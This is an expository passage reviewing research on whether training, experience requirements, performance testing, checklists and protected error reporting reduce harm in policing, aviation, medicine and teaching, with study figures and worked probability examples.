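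New York's one-day course taught officers about implicit bias and how they might manage it. Implicit bias means the associations people make with race or other traits without intending to. *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2020) found that officers understood the idea better afterwards, but found too little evidence to conclude that the course reduced racial and ethnic disparities in stops, searches, arrests or the use of force. The study could have missed a small effect. Some of the disparity may also have causes that a one-day course could not change, such as where commanders send patrols.

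Police officers in Louisville, Kentucky, took a de-escalation course in which they worked through scenarios involving someone in crisis without a gun, and practised keeping their distance, slowing things down and talking. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the impact of de-escalation training on police behavior*, estimated that the course cut incidents of force by 28%, injuries to members of the public by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. Officers report their own use of force, so the drop in incidents could partly reflect what they chose to write down. But they have less reason to hide their own injuries, which fell the most.

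The two trials fit the view that practice works and lectures don't, but they can't establish it because they measured different things. The Louisville trial measured how often officers used force, while the New York trial measured whether they used their powers evenly across groups, which is much harder to change. The course also didn't fix the Louisville department, where the US Justice Department reported a pattern of excessive force in 2023. That investigation began after officers killed Breonna Taylor in her home in 2020.

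Driver education shows that training can backfire. In DeKalb County, Georgia, researchers in the late 1970s randomly assigned about 16,000 high-school students to a long, carefully designed driving course, a short one, or none at school. The long course included practice in a simulator, on a closed range and on the road. Lund, Williams and Zador (1986) reanalysed the results in *High school driver education* and found that students assigned to the long course were more likely to get a licence, got it sooner, and were more likely to crash than those assigned to no school course.

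In terms of the economic model of accidents, the course may have lowered *p*, the chance of harm on each trip, but it raised *z*, the number of trips. If a course makes each trip 5% safer and leads teenagers to take 15% more trips, crashes rise by about 9%. The same could happen wherever a certificate gives people permission or confidence to do something dangerous more often. Driving is useful, so a parent might accept the trade, but a county that paid for the course to reduce crashes ended up with more of them.

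The fullest summary for ordinary workplaces is *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* by Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012), which included only randomised trials, 22 in all. They found strong evidence that training changes how workers behave, but insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries and illness. They advised employers to keep training people but not to expect large effects on health from training alone.

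### Flying hours

Many rules treat experience as a substitute for a direct measure of skill. One of the strictest followed another crash, in February 2009, when a regional airliner operated by Colgan Air stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. The captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls when he should have pushed forward. In response to the crash, Congress passed a law in 2010 under which US airline co-pilots generally need 1,500 hours of flying. Before the rule took effect in 2013, they could start with 250. Pilots trained by the armed forces need 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation degrees need 1,000.

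Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours when they crashed. The rule would have affected them earlier, since the captain had only about 600 when the airline hired him. But he had since flown thousands more without learning the right response to a stall. He had also failed several flight tests, arguably a better warning than his hours.

Supporters of the rule often cite the long period without a major US airline crash, which lasted from 2009 until January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington. But that period began four years before the rule took effect, and Congress also ordered changes to stall training and pilots' rest in the same law. With so few crashes, nobody can tell what effect each change had.

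Studies of pilots have had mixed results. Li, Baker and colleagues (2003), in *Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement in a Cohort of Professional Pilots*, followed 3,306 commuter and air taxi pilots for about ten years. Those who began with 5,000 to 9,999 hours had less than half the crash risk of those with fewer, and the risk did not fall further beyond 10,000. Experience may have protected them, or the weaker pilots may have left the profession before reaching 5,000 hours. In either case, the study provides little evidence about how crash risk differs between pilots with 250 hours and those with 1,500.

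The *Pilot source study* (Smith, Bjerke and colleagues, 2010) examined that lower range using the training records of about 2,000 new pilots at regional airlines. Those who did best in training tended to have 500 to 1,000 hours, and to have taken an aviation degree or worked as flying instructors. The study measured performance in training, not safety, and pilots whom airlines hire early may be the most promising ones. Still, the result counts against the idea that more hours are always better. A pilot can build up hours by towing banners alone in good weather in a single-engined plane, which teaches very little about managing an icy approach with a colleague in a twin-engined airliner.

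Flying hours also cannot make up for information that pilots were never given. For instance, before the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, pilots' manuals did not describe the automatic system that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

### Years in practice

Among physicians, more experience is often associated with lower-quality care. *Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 62 evaluations that related performance to a doctor's age or years in practice. Older or longer-serving doctors did worse on every measure in 32 of the evaluations and better on every measure in only one. Many of the evaluations tested knowledge or adherence to current guidelines, so the results partly reflect knowledge going out of date. A doctor who is behind on guidelines can still be good at noticing that something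 is wrong with a patient.

Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, used deaths instead. They studied 736,537 hospital admissions of patients aged 65 and over, treated by 18,854 hospitalists, who are doctors that specialise in the general care of people in hospital. Patients usually get whichever hospitalist is on shift, which makes it less likely that older doctors simply had sicker patients. After adjustment, the share of patients who died within 30 days was:

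| Age of doctor | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% |
| 40–49 | 11.1% |
| 50–59 | 11.3% |
| 60 and over | 12.1% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is one extra death for every 77 patients. It disappeared among doctors who treated large numbers of patients. The study compared different doctors at one point in time, so it cannot show whether doctors get worse as they age or whether those who trained in the 1970s were always different. But it does not support the idea that long service makes up for seeing few patients.

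Skill still matters. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, asked 20 surgeons in Michigan each to submit a video of a gastric bypass, a common weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing who was operating. The researchers compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had complications in 14.5% of cases, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter, and died more often (0.26% compared with 0.05%).

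Each quarter contained only five surgeons, and the better surgeons may have worked with better teams. They also performed many more of these operations each year, which could be a cause or a result of their skill. Even so, a gap of nearly three to one from a single video that each surgeon chose suggests that watching people work can reveal much more than counting their years in the job.

### When experience teaches

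Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how badly experts' intuitions can go wrong, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying fire commanders whose intuitions were very good. They set out to find where they disagreed, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

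Fire commanders meet both conditions. A burning building gives signs before a floor collapses, and a commander who misreads them finds out within minutes. People who pick stocks or forecast distant political events don't meet them, because the cues are too weak to learn from, however long anyone tries. Kahneman and Klein warn that experts' confidence doesn't show whether their judgment is reliable, since people feel sure in both kinds of work.

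Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected them.

The two conditions apply to individual tasks rather than whole professions. An experienced nurse may be excellent at spotting that a baby is becoming ill, because she learns within a day or so whether she was right. The same nurse may have no idea whether her way of checking morphine doses is safe, because serious overdoses are too rare for her to learn from, yet she will probably feel equally experienced at both tasks.

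The Portland captain was in a similar position. He got immediate feedback on every landing, and there is no reason to doubt he was good at them. But on thousands of flights nothing much was wrong, so a crew that deferred to him and kept quiet about its worries would have arrived safely. He probably learned from this that his way of running a flight deck worked.

This also best explains what drills are for. Training is most valuable where people learn little from the job itself, and rare emergencies are the clearest example. A midwife might wait years to see enough cases of shoulder dystocia to get good at handling it, and her mistakes while learning would harm babies. With a mannequin she can try the manoeuvre ten times in a morning and find out each time whether it worked. Pilots can practise engine failures the same way in simulators.

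### When to expect training to work

Someone deciding whether to pay for a course can make a rough estimate by multiplying four numbers together:

1. the share of the harm that happens because people lack the skill
2. the share of those people who will have the skill after the course and still have it months later
3. the share of occasions on which they will use it at work
4. the share of harm that using it prevents

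Suppose a hospital attributes half of its overdoses to mistakes in converting units, and it runs a course to teach nurses that skill. If 80% of the nurses who lack the skill learn and retain it, they use it on 70% of the occasions when they need it, and using it prevents 90% of these overdoses, the course would cut all overdoses by about 25% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9). None of these guesses is especially pessimistic, yet about three quarters of the overdoses would remain. If the course also leads the hospital to let more nurses give opioids, the hospital has to weigh the extra doses against the gain, as DeKalb County should have done with the extra driving.

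The hospital can check most of these numbers cheaply. For the first, it can ask nurses to work through a few prescriptions before booking a course. If they get them right when someone is watching but wrong on the ward, they have the skill, and the hospital should look at staffing, equipment or incentives instead. For the second, it can repeat the exercise six months after the course, when nurses may have forgotten much of what they learned. The third requires observing ordinary shifts, as the airline auditors do. A low figure usually means the ward is too busy or the managers don't care, and more teaching won't fix either problem. The fourth is the hardest to know in advance, and the best guide is a trial that measured the same harm.

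The people who make the guesses should be honest about what they will be able to measure afterwards. If a hospital has 20 overdoses a year and a course cuts the underlying rate by 25%, it can expect 15. But even if the rate didn't change, chance alone would often move the count from 20 to 15 or 25. A single year's figures therefore will not show whether the course worked. The hospital will learn more by checking whether nurses on an ordinary night shift now convert the units correctly.

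## Testing people, with and without consequences

A test can be useful even if it teaches nothing. It can show people what they are doing badly, which they may never find out on the job. It can stop people who fail from practising. If pay or employment depends on the result, it also gives people a reason to try harder. In practice, most tests do several of these things at once, so it is hard to tell which one is having an effect.

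### Pilots' proficiency checks

US airline captains must pass a proficiency check at least once a year, and between these annual checks they must either take an extra one or complete approved simulator training. In the simulator, an examiner has them handle emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. They must also fly an ordinary route once a year with an examiner watching.

If a pilot fails a manoeuvre, the examiner may coach him on the spot and let him try again. He loses work only if he still can't do it, because the airline then isn't allowed to use him until he passes a new check.

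The Portland captain had recently passed a check, but a check covers only what the examiner thinks to test. The Colgan Air captain failed tests but kept his career because he passed the repeats, which suggests that examiners should look at a pilot's whole record as well as his latest attempt. Nobody knows how many crashes the checks prevent, because there are no unchecked airline pilots to compare with.

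### Three ways of evaluating teachers

School districts have attached very different consequences to similar classroom observations, and Cincinnati's were mild. Over a year, an experienced teacher from another school observed each teacher three times, and a school administrator did so once. They scored dozens of specific skills, such as how the teacher used questions, and gave written feedback after each visit. For teachers with tenure, a very low final score led to a support programme and a small risk of dismissal. More than 90% of teachers ended up in the top two of four categories, so few had much to fear.

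Taylor and Tyler (2012), in *The Effect of Evaluation on Teacher Performance*, followed 105 mid-career teachers and compared the scores of each teacher's pupils before, during and after the evaluation year. The district had set most evaluation dates years earlier, based on when it hired each teacher, so it is less likely that teachers were evaluated just as they were improving anyway. Pupils' maths scores were 0.11 standard deviations higher after the evaluation than before it, enough to lift a pupil in the middle of the range by about 4.5 percentile points. Reading scores did not improve.

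The gain was only 0.05 during the evaluation year, which could have been chance, and it grew afterwards. If teachers had only been making an effort for the observers, it should have been largest that year. The weakest teachers also improved most. Both results suggest that teachers learned something from the feedback, though Taylor and Tyler could not rule out a lasting increase in effort. These teachers had worked for 8 to 17 years without a rigorous evaluation, so a district that already gives detailed feedback should expect a smaller gain.

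Education Next's *Can Teacher Evaluation Improve Teaching?* puts the cost of this feedback at about $7,500 per teacher evaluated, mostly for the evaluators' salaries. The evaluations also took good teachers out of the classroom to work as evaluators.

Washington DC attached much harsher consequences. Its IMPACT scheme, which began in 2009, scored each teacher from 100 to 400. For most teachers, the score depended mainly on five classroom observations. The district dismissed anyone who scored below 175. Teachers with 175 to 249 had one year to reach 250 or lose their jobs, while those with 250 to 349 faced no special consequence. Teachers with 350 or more got a bonus of up to $25,000, and a large permanent pay rise if they scored that high again the next year.

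A teacher with 249 points is probably about as good as one with 250, but only the teacher with 249 is under threat. Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, used this cutoff to estimate the effect of the threat, and found no significant effect in the scheme's first year. In the second year, when the district first dismissed people for two poor ratings in a row, the threat raised the share of teachers who left voluntarily by 11 percentage points, from about 20%. Those who stayed scored about 12.6 points higher the next year than they otherwise would have. This is 0.27 standard deviations of teachers' scores, or about half of what a new teacher gains in the first three years.

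The evidence is weaker because the threat also changed who stayed. Teachers who expected to improve anyway may have been more likely to stay, in which case the threat sorted teachers rather than making them better. Dee and Wyckoff doubt that teachers could predict their scores that well, and argue that the distinction doesn't matter for policy because pupils get better teaching either way. It would matter to a manager who can't replace the people who leave. Washington could replace them, and its new hires averaged 281 points in their first year, compared with 255 for the teachers who had just left in their last.

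The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a US Education Department service that grades research, ruled that the 2013 paper did not meet its standards because it lacked information about who dropped out and how similar the groups were at the start. Dee and Wyckoff's 2015 journal version has the same main results. *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?*, a later study of a redesigned IMPACT, also found that an immediate threat of dismissal made teachers more likely to leave.

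Bonuses alone have a poorer record. Dee and Wyckoff describe a randomised trial in Nashville that offered maths teachers up to $15,000 if their pupils did well enough in tests. It had no detectable effect on the pupils' results or the teachers' effort. Perhaps the teachers were already trying, or didn't know what to do differently.

The Gates Foundation funded the most ambitious attempt. From 2009, three school districts and four groups of charter schools measured teaching through observations and pupils' progress, and used the results in hiring, training, pay, tenure and dismissal. In *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2018) compared these sites with similar ones outside the programme. By 2014–15, pupils' achievement and dropout rates were, with minor exceptions, not dramatically better at the programme's sites. A modest benefit is still possible, but Gutierrez,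 Weinberger and Engberg (2016) had found an upward trend in five of six estimates of achievement and hoped for further gains. Newly hired teachers were no more effective either, according to THE Journal's *Gates 'Effective Teaching' Initiative Delivers Few Benefits in Face of Failures* (2018).

| | What differed between the groups | What they had in common | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati | Whether the teacher had been evaluated yet | The same teachers, with little at stake | Maths up 0.11 standard deviations among pupils, reading unchanged |
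| Washington | Whether the teacher faced dismissal | Observations, feedback and coaching | More weak teachers left, and those who stayed scored 0.27 standard deviations higher among teachers |
| Gates programme | Whether the schools had the whole package | Similar pupils and schools | No dramatic improvement |

The two standard deviations are not comparable, because pupils' test scores and teachers' ratings are different scales. The Gates result is consistent with the others. Washington's figure applies to teachers near the cut-off, a small part of the workforce, while the Gates comparison covers whole school systems, which used the scores in personnel decisions to varying degrees. States were also changing their policies at the time, so some of the comparison schools may have been doing similar things. Valdosta State University's *Gates’ Teacher Effectiveness Initiative Fell Short, Study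 Finds* quotes the evaluators' suggestion that the programme "succeeded more at measuring teaching effectiveness than at using the information".

### Making doctors renew their certificates

A rule change for American internists, who specialise in adult medicine, let researchers study repeat testing. Internists certified before 1990 could keep their certificates for life, but those certified later had to renew every ten years by passing an exam and completing coursework, a process called maintenance of certification.

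In 2014, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues compared doctors certified in 1991, who had to renew their certification, with doctors certified in 1989, who did not. The requirement had no detectable effect on how often patients were hospitalized for conditions that good outpatient care can usually control, but yearly costs rose by $167 less per patient in the 1991 group. Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, also in 2014, compared 105 internists at four Veterans hospitals on ten measures of care and found no significant differences between those who had to renew and those who did not.

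Neither study tested whether the original exam keeps bad doctors out, since everyone in both groups had passed it. The second was also small, and doctors in the Veterans system share procedures that may even out their care. Still, it isn't surprising that renewal did so little. A doctor learns almost nothing about her everyday care from an exam every ten years, while a pilot has to show an examiner every year that he can land with a failed engine.

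### Publishing surgeons' death rates

A test can have serious consequences even if no employer or regulator acts on it. In December 1990, New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked heart arteries. In 1992 it added the names of individual surgeons. The state adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons would not look bad for taking difficult cases.

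The adjusted death rate then fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, according to Hannan and colleagues (1994) in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*. Death rates were falling elsewhere too. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that, among elderly patients, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally.

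But a death rate can fall without anyone operating better. Suppose surgeons have 1,000 candidates for surgery. Of these, 800 have a 1% risk of dying and 200 have a 10% risk, for reasons that don't appear on the state's forms. If surgeons operate on all of them, they can expect 28 deaths, or 2.8%. If they turn away half of the high-risk patients, they can expect 18 deaths in 900 operations, or 2%. If 15% of the patients they turned away then die without surgery, total deaths rise from 28 to 33, even though the published rate falls by more than a quarter.

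Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this by counting people who might have needed the operation as well as those who got it. They studied elderly Americans who had heart attacks from 1987 through 1994, a group that didn't depend on whom surgeons chose to operate on. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which began publishing surgeons' results in 1992, with changes in other states.

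- Bypass patients became healthier in the two states. Their use of hospitals in the year before surgery, which served as the measure of illness, fell by about 4–5% relative to other states. Heart attack patients showed no such fall.
- Heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of about 13%. All of the extra operations went to healthier patients.
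- Sicker patients did worse. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. Their death rate rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other.

In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the published figures. One clear benefit was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. But costs rose, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that publication did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

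Both sets of findings may be right. A shift of 4–5% in patients' earlier hospital use seems too small to explain the whole fall in New York's death rate, so some surgery probably improved. Only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients had just had a heart attack, so the other patients may have gained more. The study also stopped in 1994, before slower improvements could show up. But the state can't measure its success by the death rate among patients surgeons agreed to treat.

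### What one year's score reveals

Even if nobody games the figures, a surgeon's death rate for one year reveals very little. Suppose a surgeon does 100 operations a year on patients with an expected death rate of 2%. A less able colleague has the same kind of patients but twice the death rate. If deaths are independent, the chance that *k* of the 100 patients die is

C(100, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>100 − *k*</sup>

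where *p* is the risk for each patient and C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* patients out of 100. This gives:

| Deaths in the year | Average surgeon (2%) | Worse surgeon (4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 2% |
| 1 or 2 | 54% | 22% |
| 3 or 4 | 27% | 40% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 37% |

The worse surgeon has two deaths or fewer in nearly a quarter of years, and so looks average or better. Suppose the state investigates anyone with five or more deaths in a year, and that ten surgeons in every hundred have the doubled risk. It will investigate about four of those ten and about five of the ninety average surgeons. More than half of the surgeons it investigates will be average ones who had an unlucky year.

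More data helps, and New York eventually pooled three years of results for each surgeon. Over 300 operations, a limit of 11 deaths would catch about two thirds of the worse surgeons and only about 4% of the average ones. But by then each worse surgeon will have had about six more deaths than an average colleague.

Small numbers also encourage surgeons to avoid risky patients. Imagine a surgeon who has had four deaths by November and is asked to operate on someone with a 20% risk of dying. Even if the state adjusts for that risk perfectly, there is a one in five chance that the patient will die and her record will look much worse. She can avoid that risk by suggesting another hospital.

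### Designing a test

The designer first has to decide what to measure. Patients and pupils care about outcomes, but outcomes work best as scores when they are frequent and mostly under the person's control. When serious harm is rare, it is usually better to watch people work. Most visits should be unannounced, as they were in Cincinnati and Washington.

The choice of scorer matters because people dislike giving colleagues bad marks. Cincinnati trained its evaluators and required them to score videotaped lessons accurately before they could evaluate anyone. The final scores were still generous, though marks for individual skills were much less so. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but they cost more and may know less about the job. AI developers that test their own models also have to decide how much to rely on outsiders.

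The designer also has to decide what happens after a bad result. Feedback is the better response when people lack a skill, and a threat when they have the skill but aren't using it, as long as they believe the threat. Washington's threat to dismiss teachers had little effect until the district carried it out. It seemed to work best on teachers within a few points of the score they needed to keep their jobs, who could see that a little more effort would get them there. Someone far below the standard may need a different job, if the employer can find a better replacement.

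Gaming is easiest to spot with a measure that the people being tested can't easily influence. In Washington, principals might have inflated the marks of teachers they wanted to save, but visiting evaluators recorded gains of about the same size, and pupils' test scores rose too. Pupils' tests can also be rigged, but Dee and Wyckoff's results held when they excluded the few classrooms where investigators had found serious violations. For surgeons, the equivalent is to follow every patient who might have needed the operation, including those no surgeon would accept.

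## Redesigning the work and protecting error reports

Besides training people or holding them accountable, an organization can redesign the work. If a nurse picks up the wrong strength of morphine from a drawer that holds both, for example, the hospital can store the two strengths separately. Teaching, testing or threatening the nurse would still leave them in the same drawer. To make such changes, the hospital needs to know which errors are happening, and often only the person who made an error can report it. Supporters of redesign therefore usually also want to protect people who report their own mistakes.

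### Forcing functions, cross-checks and checklists

A forcing function is a design feature that stops people from going on until they do the right thing. Drivers can't shift most automatic cars out of park without pressing the brake. Manufacturers make syringes for oral medicines with a tip that doesn't fit an intravenous line, so nobody can inject the medicine into a vein by mistake. These devices work just as well when the driver or nurse is tired, because they don't depend on attention.

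A cross-check depends on the attention of two people. Suppose a nurse draws up a wrong dose once in 1,000 times, and a colleague who works out the dose for herself misses one wrong dose in ten. Then patients get a wrong dose once in 10,000 times. If the colleague only glances at the syringe and misses half of the errors, the rate is one in 2,000. If the first nurse also makes twice as many errors because she knows someone will check, the rate is one in 1,000, the same as with no check.

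A checklist is the weakest barrier of the three. It reminds people of steps they might forget and gives junior staff an agreed moment to speak up, but it can't stop anyone who ticks the boxes without checking.

Stronger barriers also block people who have a good reason to go ahead, so designers usually include an override for emergencies. If staff need the override every day to do their work, they stop noticing the warning that comes with it.

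### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item checklist for surgical teams, with steps such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counting the sponges before the patient leaves. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Deaths fell by almost half. The WHO estimated that the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's health service began a national programme within weeks.

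From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

| | WHO study, before | WHO study, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
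|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Patients with complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The result for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of dying to a 3% rise, which rules out the halving in the WHO study but leaves room for a smaller, useful benefit. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, about 64 fewer patients died in those three months.

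The many minor operations in Ontario's figures, such as eye surgery, don't explain the difference, even though they rarely kill anyone. Among patients who stayed in hospital, 1.71% died before the checklist was introduced, a rate similar to the WHO study's, and 1.58% died afterwards.

Perhaps many teams didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but they were scoring themselves, usually through a nurse in the operating theatre. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted these figures in an editorial, summarised in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Patients there were much less likely to die when the team completed it, but this is poor evidence that the checklist saved them, since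 a team with a dying patient has less time to complete it.

The WHO study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff knew researchers were watching. Most other studies with large effects combined the checklist with team training or much longer checklists covering the whole hospital stay. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or something similar.

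In a reply published by Longwoods, supporters of the checklist said they were troubled by the methods of Urbach's study and worried that the study would harm patients. One of them had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada. Urbach and colleagues did not observe any operations, so they can't tell whether the checklist failed or surgeons ignored it. They did show that a hospital can report near-perfect compliance without a detectable improvement in its patients' survival. A ministry that wants more than reported compliance has to send observers into operating rooms.

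### Catheter infections in Michigan

A central venous catheter is a narrow tube that a doctor inserts into a large vein, with its tip near the heart. Bacteria can travel along it into the blood. Doctors already knew five precautions that make this less likely, but they often didn't take all of them: washing their hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes and wearing a gown and mask, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin, and taking the catheter out as soon as the patient no longer needs it.

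*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme to reduce these infections in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Units put everything a doctor needed to insert a catheter on one cart. A nurse went through a checklist and stopped the doctor if they skipped a step, unless it was an emergency. Staff discussed every day which catheters they could remove, and each unit regularly received its own infection figures. Training and discipline could not have made doctors use chlorhexidine, an antiseptic, if their hospital didn't stock it. The organisers also wrote to hospitals' chief executives to ask them to stock it. Only 19% of the hospitals had included it in their catheter kits at the start, and six weeks after the letter 64% had it on their carts.

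Researchers measure these infections per 1,000 catheter-days. A catheter-day is one day that one patient has a catheter. The mean rate fell from 7.7 before the programme to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Pronovost and colleagues estimated a fall of 66%.

The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. The zero is partly due to how few infections a single unit would expect in that time, so it doesn't show that the typical unit had eliminated them. A typical unit had about 500 catheter-days in three months. At a rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would expect 0.7 infections, and by chance it would have none in about half of all quarters.

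The study had no control group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no data from before the programme. But the estimated fall in infections was even larger among the 53 units that reported continuously from the start. Hospitals' infection-control staff, who worked independently of the units, counted the infections. Later research has also been mostly encouraging. In a randomised trial in other hospitals, infections fell faster in the units that used the programme. The effect on deaths is less clear. One comparison found that deaths in hospital fell more in Michigan than in the surrounding region, but it found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days.

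### Why it worked, and what happened in England

Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, think the common newspaper account, which credited a simple checklist, gets the programme badly wrong. On their account, units joined because others had. Staff then met twice a year at workshops of up to 500 people, talked regularly by telephone, and came to see infections as a problem they could solve rather than a normal part of intensive care. The meetings included the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection.

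The programme also used a good deal of accountability. Each unit could see how its infection rate compared with the others', and nobody wanted to be the worst. The organisers feared that exposure would destroy trust, so they did not publish the rates and showed units one another's figures without names. If a unit didn't send in its data, they contacted the hospital's chief executive, and they were prepared to ask the unit to leave. They also told nurses to telephone them if a doctor refused to follow the checklist. No nurse called, but some said that threatening to call worked very well. Some doctors did call, to complain that the programme was "fomenting revolution among nurses".

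So Michigan doesn't show that redesign works without accountability. Staff answered to a colleague standing beside them for how they inserted each catheter. The usual consequence, having to stop and do it properly, was much milder and quicker than a lawsuit.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues developed their explanation after the programme, from the organisers' recollections and social theory. Two of the five authors had helped run the programme, and nobody had observed the units while it was under way. Their explanation fits what happened, but it doesn't establish how much each part of the programme contributed. The cart and the chlorhexidine may have accounted for most of the effect.

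Between 2009 and 2011, England tried to repeat Michigan's success in more than 200 intensive care units, which joined in four groups. By the end, the infection rate was 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly the same as Michigan's. But each new group started with a rate close to what the previous group had reached after joining. Units that had not yet joined had been improving just as fast, and so had the figures for infections that patients caught outside intensive care. Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2012), in *‘Matching Michigan’*, concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement across the health service. Some of the fall may not have been real. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later study, puts the total fall in adult units at 60%, but notes that hospitals varied a lot in how they detected and reported infections.

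If the English study had compared only the beginning and the end, as the Michigan study did, the programme would have looked very successful. This casts some doubt on the Michigan result too, though Pronovost and colleagues say nothing similar was happening in other states at the time.

For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which took part in the Matching Michigan programme. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their work, and staff in five said it had boosted existing efforts. The other 11 units changed little. The health department had been promoting the same procedures since 2007, so the main change for some doctors was having to wear a hat. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they should use the checklist while inserting the catheter, and staff in only two consistently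 did so.

A government agency ran the English programme after years of infection targets that many staff thought punitive. Units had little contact with each other after the first training sessions, and some suspected that officials would use their figures against them. In the unit that changed most, staff were shocked to discover that their infection rate was high. A determined senior doctor then had nurses watch him insert catheters and interrupt him if he did something wrong, so that junior doctors could see that the rules applied to everyone.

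England started with a lower infection rate than Michigan (3.7 in the first group, compared with 7.7 in Michigan), so it had less room to improve. A hospital thinking of buying a famous programme should find out whether its staff already do what the programme teaches.

### Immunity in exchange for information

Michigan's organisers could count infections, but when a pilot misreads a chart and notices in time, people outside the cockpit may never know. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning on to TWA.

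The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975 and promised not to punish pilots who used it, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, took over the reports, and it has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the reporter for details. NASA then removes names and other identifying information, sends back the part of the form with the reporter's name as a dated receipt, and puts the account in a database that anyone can search. It also sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them.

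The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report itself as evidence against her. And if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, perhaps because a controller saw it on radar, she can produce the receipt and avoid a fine or suspension. The FAA can still put the violation on her record. To escape the penalty, she must meet several conditions:

- She sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.
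- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that she lacked the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her to have committed another violation in the past five years.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them, so the protection is narrower than "immunity" suggests. It covers honest errors that did not lead to an accident, which investigators would otherwise never hear about. After an accident, investigators have wreckage and flight recorders, so they have less need to offer protection in exchange for a confession.

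Airlines also run their own reporting schemes. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, which the FAA began in the 1990s, a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews every report. The committee can send a pilot for more training but doesn't seek to punish him unless he intentionally disregarded safety, committed a crime, was under the influence of drink or drugs, or lied. Unlike NASA, the committee knows who the pilot is, so it can find out what he misunderstood and check that he has learned it, but he has to trust his employer more.

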